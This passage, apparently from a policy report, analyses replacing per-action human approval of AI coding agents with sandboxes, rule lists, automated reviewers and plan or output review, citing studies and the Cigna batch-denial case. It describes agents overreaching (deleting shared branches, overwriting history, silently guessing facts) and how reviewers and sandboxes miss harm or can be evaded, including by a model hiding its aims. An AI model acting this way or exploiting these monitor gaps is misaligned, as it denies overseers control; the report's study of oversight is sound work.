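More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In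 four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

The researchers attribute this pattern to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on code and human effort, with that elasticity. Doubling both would double output, but doubling the code alone would raise it by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

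A firm in this position has a strong reason either to expand human review or to remove it, and removing it is cheaper. But Demirer and colleagues did not isolate the effect of review, much less the effect of approval prompts. If releases are slow because nobody has decided what to build, dropping approval will produce more unfinished code.

### Outsiders, rivals and vendors

In the opening example, the firm would keep the weak check if it had to pay about a fifth of the outsiders' losses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in general terms in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, each firm chooses the level of checking that minimises its total spending on checks and on its share of the harm. The firm checks more as that share rises, and as the share approaches zero, checking falls to the lowest feasible level, even though society would be better off with more.

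Competition can make this worse. Catalini and colleagues argue that if buyers cannot tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, a careful firm has higher costs but cannot charge more. Competitors selling cheaper, unchecked work then drive that firm out of the market.

This theory is plausible, but the evidence on rivalry is indirect. He and colleagues note that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Neither policy told anyone to skip approval, but an engineer with an output target has a reason to approve actions faster. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and making sure that the person who oversees an agent does not benefit from approving its work.

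Vendors that charge by usage also have an interest in removing approval, because they earn more when their agents run for longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. The researchers did not record approval settings, so their data cannot show how much of the extra spending came from agents that ran without approval prompts.

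The vendor's incentives are mixed, however. A customer on a flat subscription costs the vendor more when agents run longer, and an agent that deletes a customer's database hurts the vendor's business. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation its automated reviewer uses. But vendors choose the default setting, so many organisations can lose per-action approval without weighing its benefits and drawbacks.

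### Is human verification becoming the scarce resource?

Catalini and colleagues think these pressures will grow because AI makes work cheaper much faster than people can learn to check it. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is:

expert's wage × time before a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience

Firms use agents wherever an agent costs less than a person, including for some tasks where verification costs more than the firm is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". How soon a mistake shows up also varies, from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for some bad investments.

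They also expect the supply of expertise to shrink. Junior staff lose the routine work that used to train them, and experts who correct an agent produce data that can train it to replace them. Human verification would then limit how much useful work agents can do.

The model is theoretical and was not fitted to data. It implies that people will check a smaller share of work as agents produce more. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this well, because its pool of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work.

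The evidence from open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Work with no trace of AI got a human review about 80% of the time throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted work was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

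Among the most automated group of contributors, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the share of work that was reviewed fell below 30%. But only about half of this group's work was reviewed in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so much of the difference between them and other contributors predates the agents.

The theory also predicts that unchecked work will cause hidden damage. He and colleagues found no increase in reversed changes, but that figure would not include damage nobody has noticed. A company could test the prediction by having independent experts examine a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed.

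Catalini and colleagues' argument is most open to challenge where they warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems can share the same blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. This seriously weakens the claim that people must do the checking. It doesn't settle whether AI systems share blind spots, because Anthropic inserted the dangerous commands into the prompts, and a similar model might be more likely to approve an agent's own mistakes.

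The theory makes an exception for work that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. Code with good automatic tests partly fits this exception. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that careful human attention is scarce, not the original claim that verification as a whole is scarce.

### Review that survives on paper

An organisation can also keep the approval step but stop doing the review. Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled some of these reviews.

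Software compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on Cigna's list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes.

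The system was worthwhile because signing cost so little. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal denials from the system. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to reimburse him for a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

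Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple matching software, not AI, covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and led to denials of less than 1% of the company's claims. Because the review happened after treatment, Cigna said, it did not deny anyone care, and most patients paid nothing extra.

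These points limit the harm the system could have done, but they don't explain what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds. It is also unclear how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a letter in which a member of Congress said that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but that figure apparently did not come from Cigna's commercial plans.

A small change to the inequality explains why a check like this survives. Let R be the value to the firm of having a person's approval on record. The firm keeps the approval step when:

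p × d × L + R > c

If reviewers approve actions without reading them, d is zero and so is the first part. But at $90 an hour, a 1.2-second approval costs only $0.03, so the step is still worth keeping if the record of approval is worth more than that. The record might satisfy a regulator or an auditor, or let the firm blame the person who approved the action.

A milder version of this happened at the software company. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but no one can tell which from the records. The same would be true of a log of approved agent actions.

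### Liability, insurance and audit

The Cigna case also shows that a company that promises human review may face legal risk if the review is a formality. Members of Cigna's health plans sued, and in spring 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty could go forward, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

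Such pressure arrives slowly. A court filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence more than three years after the first report. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

Firms will discount a loss they may never have to pay. In the opening example, suppose outsiders have a one-in-five chance of recovering their $50,000 from the firm. The firm's expected loss from a harmful action rises to $15,000, and the weak check is worth just over $0.20, which is barely enough for the firm to keep it. If the chance is one in ten, the check is worth $0.14 and the firm drops it.

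The law can raise these odds by making claims easier to win. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software without proving negligence. But those claims are mainly against the software's maker, so the directive puts less pressure on a firm that uses someone else's agent carelessly.

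Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. If a policy covers everything above the first $1,000 of a $5,000 loss, the firm gains even less from preventing that loss. An insurer can correct this by charging more to firms that lack effective checks, but it needs to know which checks work. Catalini and colleagues expect vendors to compete by guaranteeing their agents' results and paying when they fail. Such a vendor would have a direct financial reason to measure how often its agents cause harm.

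Audits help only if they test whether reviewers properly check the actions they approve. An auditor who samples approval records can confirm that an authorised person approved each action, but a 1.2-second approval would pass that test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and checking whether people take longer over more complex actions. They also warn that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

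Concern about risk can restrain a company even without a lawsuit. Nuro refused to let its engineers skip all checks, the riskiest option, partly because of legal concerns. The engineers still gave up per-action approval and moved to automated review.

### Article 14 and the limits of mandatory oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the rule.

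The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A firm that expects the later dates has less reason to pay for oversight now.

Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, questions whether such rules work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by reassuring the public and legitimising a flawed system. It also shifts responsibility from those who chose the system to the person operating it.

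Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. He wrote about government decisions, but the argument applies to any company that defends a risky agent by saying that a person approves its actions.

The lawsuit against Cigna is a partial answer to Green. The requirement for a doctor's evaluation did not ensure careful review, but it gave patients a standard to hold the company to. Article 14 also requires more than a signature. A company whose reviewers spent a second on each decision would struggle to show that they understood the system well enough to override it. How much this matters will depend on whether regulators test what reviewers catch or accept a written description of the process.

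### When dropping approval is the right decision

Dropping approval in the opening example was bad for society because a harmful action could cost outsiders $50,000. Many agents can do far less damage. Suppose a programmer runs one on a disposable copy of a project, where the worst mistake takes an hour to repair and costs $90. With the same base rate and a catch rate of 13.6%, the firm would spend about $14,700 on approvals for each $90 mistake it prevented, which would be a waste even if the firm paid for all the harm.

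The case for dropping approval is stronger when a better check is available. A person who reviews actions alongside an automated reviewer adds only what the automated reviewer misses, which in Anthropic's experiment was six commands out of 1,053. If the same were true in the opening example, human approval would cost $0.20 per action but be worth only about $0.03, even counting the losses to outsiders.

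Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval. The comparison is not conclusive, because people in the two modes may have given their agents different work.

Keeping a weak check can also be dangerous, because a company that believes someone is reading every command may give its agent access to systems that it would otherwise have kept closed.

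A firm may not need to know exactly how often actions are harmful before it drops approval. If the worst possible loss is $90, the weak check is worth $0.20 only when more than about one action in 60 is harmful, and a short trial could show that harmful actions are rarer than that. If an action could cause $5 million of damage, the check is worth keeping unless fewer than about one action in 3.4 million is harmful, and hardly any firm could show from its own records that the rate is that low. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

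## What can replace per-action approval, and how well does it work?

An organisation that stops asking a person to approve each action can restrict what the agent is able to do, have a second model judge each action, or have people check the plan or the finished work. Restrictions are the most dependable, because they still apply when the agent misjudges a situation or the user is tired. But they cannot distinguish wanted actions from unwanted ones if the agent has the access to do both. The other methods sometimes can, though they are less dependable.

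| Substitute | What it is best at catching | What it tends to miss | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage outside a set area | Harm through files and websites the agent may use | Setting up access for new tasks |
| Fixed rules | Known dangerous commands | Harm that depends on purpose or content | Writing and updating rules |
| Automated reviewer | Actions beyond the user's request | Overreach after a vague request | Extra computation and some needless blocks |
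| Plan approval | Misunderstood goals | Choices that arise during the work | The user's time beforehand |
| Review of finished work | Mistakes that people can still undo | Irreversible actions and small errors | The user's time afterwards |

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which lets the agent's commands change files only in the folder where the agent is working and reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination. The operating system enforces both limits on the commands and on any script or program they start.

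The file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with open internet access could send out the user's secret keys, and one that could change any file could tamper with the system to get around the network limit.

The agent mostly runs without asking for approval inside the sandbox, and asks the user when a command needs something outside it. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

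In the branch example, the agent needs network access to delete branches on the shared server, so the sandbox would stop the command unless the user had already allowed connections to that server. Many programmers would have allowed them, because they need the same connection to share ordinary work.

A narrower limit can solve this. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate program holds the real login details and inspects what the agent sends to the shared codebase. It can check, for instance, that the agent is changing only the branch set aside for the task, which should stop the deletion even though the connection is open.

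Allowed destinations are a common weakness in sandboxes. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that files could leave its office work product through an internet address the product needed to function, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination means allowing everything the agent can do there.

A sandbox may also cover less than its users assume. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services still run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolates those too, but an agent with permission to change the project folder can still damage it.

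Stronger isolation takes more work to run. Users have to configure each new capability, and some tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation. The first version of Anthropic's office product ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

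### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can allow or forbid particular commands, files and websites. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the company's internal use of its coding agent. The rules let the agent view proposed code changes and read the status of servers without asking. They block a public text-sharing site and require approval for unfamiliar web addresses. Administrators can set requirements that users cannot override.

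A fixed rule gives the same result every time, however long the session has lasted and however persuasive the agent's explanation is. But it can use only the information available to the software, which is usually a command, a file's location or a web address. A rule that blocks the agent from deleting shared branches, for example, can't make an exception only for deletions the user really asked for.

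Many of the restrictions programmers write are of this second kind. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, in which programmers tell the agent in ordinary language how to behave. A language model picked out 870 security rules and checked whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce each one. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

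Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control under the strictest standard for a match, and about 16% did under the loosest. A control can enforce a ban on a particular command, but not "never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in controls do not inspect the contents of what the agent saves. They also cannot enforce an instruction to publish a package only when making a release, because a control that blocks the publish command would block it during a release too.

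The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, which came mostly from new and little-known projects. Some teams may also enforce their rules by other means, such as a program that scans for passwords. Even so, the gap is large, and a programmer can't tell from the file that a rule with the word "never" is usually only a request to the model.

Rules take little effort to apply once written, but bad ones can be worse than having no rules. Many users let the agent run any code in a given programming language, which allows it to do almost anything. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day, people who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than people who answered every prompt.

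### How an automated reviewer decides

Unlike fixed rules, an automated reviewer can take the user's request into account. In March 2026, Anthropic published the design of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Rules allow file reads and searches because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because the user can inspect and undo them later. The rest, including most shell commands and anything that reaches the web, go to a language model that first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model checks the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and the action is blocked only if this slower stage also flags it.

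The reviewer has a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems, with some exceptions. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. In the branch example, the delete command would go to the filter and then to the slower stage, which should block it because the user's request was vague.

Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes the results of earlier actions because they might contain planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer can lack useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, nothing the reviewer sees shows whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

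When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a needless block usually leads to one more attempt without interrupting the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a small effect on computation, cost and speed, and says the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the systems involved.

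### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. If 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the base rate in this report's first example, the quick filter alone would stop about 19 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about 17 and block 40 harmless ones. Missing about two more harmful actions to avoid some 800 needless blocks is a reasonable trade for ordinary coding but may not be for a production database.

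The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the test provides little evidence about harmful actions that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the branch's saved history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects.

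Anthropic considers the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks. It calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and says the reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

### The August results

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell as sessions went on, but the reviewer's stayed level. This is the strongest evidence that an automated reviewer can work better than the kind of human approval it replaces.

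The rise from 83% in March to 89% in August doesn't show that the reviewer improved, because the August commands had nothing to do with the agent's task and so were probably easier to recognise than real overreach. Anthropic did strengthen the reviewer between the tests, and it can now see whether code is going to a public or a private place and whether a command would discard unsaved work. But Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the August test.

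In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those under manual approval.

These sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. The chance of serious harm in an ordinary session is therefore presumably much lower than these percentages.

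The selection could also distort the comparison. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, 20 in each mode involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 40. If the systems also flagged 297 other sessions under manual approval and 813 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions involving serious harm would be 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, even though serious harm was equally common in both. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions simply because the agent does more in them. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but to rule out this explanation, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

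### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April 2026. The agent works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only its requests to go outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents within the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would have answered three requests instead of 720. Across its internal use, OpenAI estimates that the number of requests sent to people fell by a factor of roughly 200.

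In this example, the sandbox removed 93% of the actions from review before they reached the second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is not exactly a false alarm rate, because users may have approved some harmful requests without reading them. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the companies used different cases.

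OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. This should help it identify which branches a command will delete. But the extra information also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of events and to any instructions planted in a file. Adversarial testing has found ways to get past both companies' reviewers, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

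Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. It could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Anthropic likewise describes its own reviewer as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

### Approving the plan

Approving a plan lets people correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done anything, and Claude Code's users do reject 39% of plans.

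The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 often put considerable work into this stage. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One wrote the central code himself when the agent kept missing the point in its plan. They did this work because changing a design is easier than changing finished code.

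An agent may not follow even a good plan, but several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said he looked only at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. Another had learned that an agent could make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the project. Approving a plan is therefore a much weaker check if nobody compares the work with the plan.

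Some choices also arise only during the work. In the aquarium task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent could not find the child's price in six of 12 attempts, so it estimated the price. Only three of the six people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. A sensible plan, such as "look up the prices and compare them", would not have revealed either assumption.

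The agent could stop and ask about every such choice, but that would bring back the constant interruptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest interrupting only for important choices and listing the rest for the user to see. Deciding which choices are important is difficult because the same detail, such as a ticket price, can be trivial to one user and essential to another.

### Reviewing the finished work

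A review at the end interrupts the user once and lets them check the actual result. For a draft document or code that nobody is using yet, it may be enough protection. It comes too late to stop a payment or an email, and it works only if the reviewer can find the mistakes.

People often can't spot an agent's mistakes, even with its records in front of them. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, but the order contained only two of them.

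In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a flowchart draws attention to the agent's process, which can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

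The third study compared an improved checklist with the ordinary log. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed a mistake, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the checklist.

Each judgement took nearly four minutes, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes. Reviewing code can take much longer. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's code was harder to read than their own and they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

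A model can do part of this review too. OpenAI found that its code reviewer was fastest when shown only the changed lines, but it often missed how the change affected the rest of the program. So OpenAI gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code.

### Harm that no single action shows

Some harm comes from a series of actions that are each permitted. In the invoice scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a sandbox and a list of approved recipients would both let the agent email the auditor, because neither can detect that the attachment contains the raw invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

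The researchers built a monitor for such cases. It records the agent's actual actions and does not use the agent's description of them. Whenever the agent makes a new file out of old ones, the monitor marks the new file as coming from all of them, even though the agent may have used only part of one. Before an important action, it works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and compares this with the user's original restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

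In a test with 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, the monitor caught 107 violations and raised five false alarms. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in a single action and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. With its record of the accumulated state switched off, it caught only 16 of those 80. A reviewer who sees each action in isolation also lacks most of that context.

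The researchers then let the monitor block actions by two small language models acting as agents. Of 240 runs with planted instructions, 13 ended in a forbidden effect, down from 110. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. Each check took a few hundredths of a second, because the monitor follows fixed procedures and doesn't consult a language model.

These results are promising, but the conditions were favourable. The tests used prepared scenarios with clear restrictions, and the monitor usually had a complete record of what the agent did. When some records were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. An office that uses dozens of separate services may struggle to get complete records.

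Better prompts only partly help people catch harm that depends on earlier steps. Of 80 such requests, people approved 29 when they had a full log and 22 when the prompt also stated the combined consequence. When the harm ran through several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either design.

An automated reviewer that reads the whole session could in principle connect the steps. Anthropic's reviewer receives the agent's earlier commands but not their results, so it might not detect that a file contained raw invoice rows. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results, but it reviews the email only if sending it requires approval.

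### What is lost when no person looks

A person who approves an action takes some responsibility for it. If software approves it, the responsible person might be the user who started the task, the administrator who chose the settings or the manager who bought the system. A company can name that person in advance. It loses little by giving up approvals that people gave without reading the request, since those only provided someone to blame.

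Logs can help establish what happened. OpenAI records its staff's instructions to Codex, the approval decisions and the results of each action. When its security software flags unusual activity, an AI agent examines those records and sends its analysis to the security team, who judge whether the activity was a mistake or something worse. This review covers only events that set off an alert. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that a list of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability", because people struggle to find the errors in it.

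People also lose knowledge of the work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his understanding of code he hadn't written was "very surface level", and that even changing a font size had taken him quite a while. Another still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. This loss matters when an automated reviewer stops and returns a decision to a person, who may not have followed the session for hours and must judge the hardest actions with little background.

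The remaining danger is that two models may make the same mistake. The share of harmful actions that get past two reviewers is:

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the harmful actions the first one misses, 5% get past both.

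Anthropic's experiment with testers shows that such overlap can occur even between a model and people. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or 5%. The commands that the reviewer allowed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, perhaps because they looked less dangerous.

Two models could share more blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. In Claude Code, the agent and its reviewer are both versions of Claude. Anthropic's 52 cases of real overreach are a more relevant test of this, because Claude proposed those actions itself, whereas the researchers inserted the commands that the testers saw. The 17% miss rate therefore already includes some of the blind spots that the two models share, but it can't include mistakes that neither the models nor the people noticed.

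Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model removes one way for an error to spread, but both models may still have learned the same wrong assumption. Users can overlook this when they compare agents themselves. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Trusting agreement is sensible if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but he had no way of knowing whether they did.

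## When is it safe to stop reviewing each action?

If each extra approval request uses up attention that reviewers need for dangerous actions, an organisation could make its agents safer by requesting approval for fewer actions. Nobody has yet shown that real reviewers' attention runs down this way. An organisation that wants to stop requesting approval altogether must also show that harmful actions are rare enough, which can take far more evidence than a short trial provides.

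### Can more review make an agent less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled an automated filter that works with a human reviewer. The filter gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

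Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed so far, and C is their capacity, the number they can review before r starts to fall. Each review beyond C lowers r by s, which Turan set at 0.02, until r reaches r_min, which he set at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. Their chance of stopping one falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th on.

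A dangerous action can get through if the filter lets it run or a tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different filter settings on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if all actions are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
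| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. In this model, cutting review makes the agent safer only if the filter is good at leaving out harmless actions. If the filter picked 80 of the 125 actions for review at random, and the dangerous ones were evenly spread, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would stop about 41% of the dangerous actions. Reviewing everything would stop about 48%, because even a tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five.

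The model's reviewer never takes a break. Of the 125 actions, 83 count as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. For 52 of those 83, the correct label was only that a person should decide, so a careful reviewer might have allowed some of them.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters most. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the next 150, roughly in line with Anthropic's testers. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across the prompts, the reviewer catches 8% overall. A perfect filter that removed 150 harmless prompts would raise that to 17%, and most dangerous actions would still get through.

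Researchers would have to randomly vary how many prompts people answer and where the dangerous ones appear in the sequence to replace the assumed curve with a measured one. They would also have to include breaks, follow people over several days and record how often they refuse harmless actions. A fair comparison of filter settings would count all the harm, including harm from actions the filter let run.

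### Safer than what?

Suppose a company wants to replace human approval with an automated reviewer that stops 83% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its March test on real overreach. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the company compares it with. The careful reviewer in the table is hypothetical, and the other rates come from tests with different actions, so the numbers are only an illustration.

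| Current arrangement | Harmful actions that get through now, of 100 | Harmful actions that get through after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 17 |
| Approval as Anthropic's testers did it | 86 | 17 |
| Careful approval that stops 95% | 5 | 17 |

The fairest way to judge a replacement for human review is usually to compare it with what would happen if the company kept its current check. Staff who answer hundreds of prompts a day are probably too tired to review each one carefully, but the company should measure its own staff's catch rate before assuming so. Perversely, this comparison also makes any replacement look better if the company lets its human review decay.

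For the few serious actions, whatever replaces human review should have to match careful review, because the company has time to review those actions carefully. Reviewing 10,000 actions would take about 92 hours at 33 seconds each, the time per action with the best prompt in the November 2026 experiment. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's February study, reviewing only those would take 44 minutes.

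Careful reviewers also disagree with one another. Doctronic, one of a few companies that Utah lets test medical AI under state supervision, uses its system to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

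The first figure falls short of a 95% agreement target, while the second meets it. Only disagreements were reviewed again, so the procedure could raise the figure but never lower it. A second opinion on some cases where the first physician agreed would have made the test fairer. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

### What a clean record can prove

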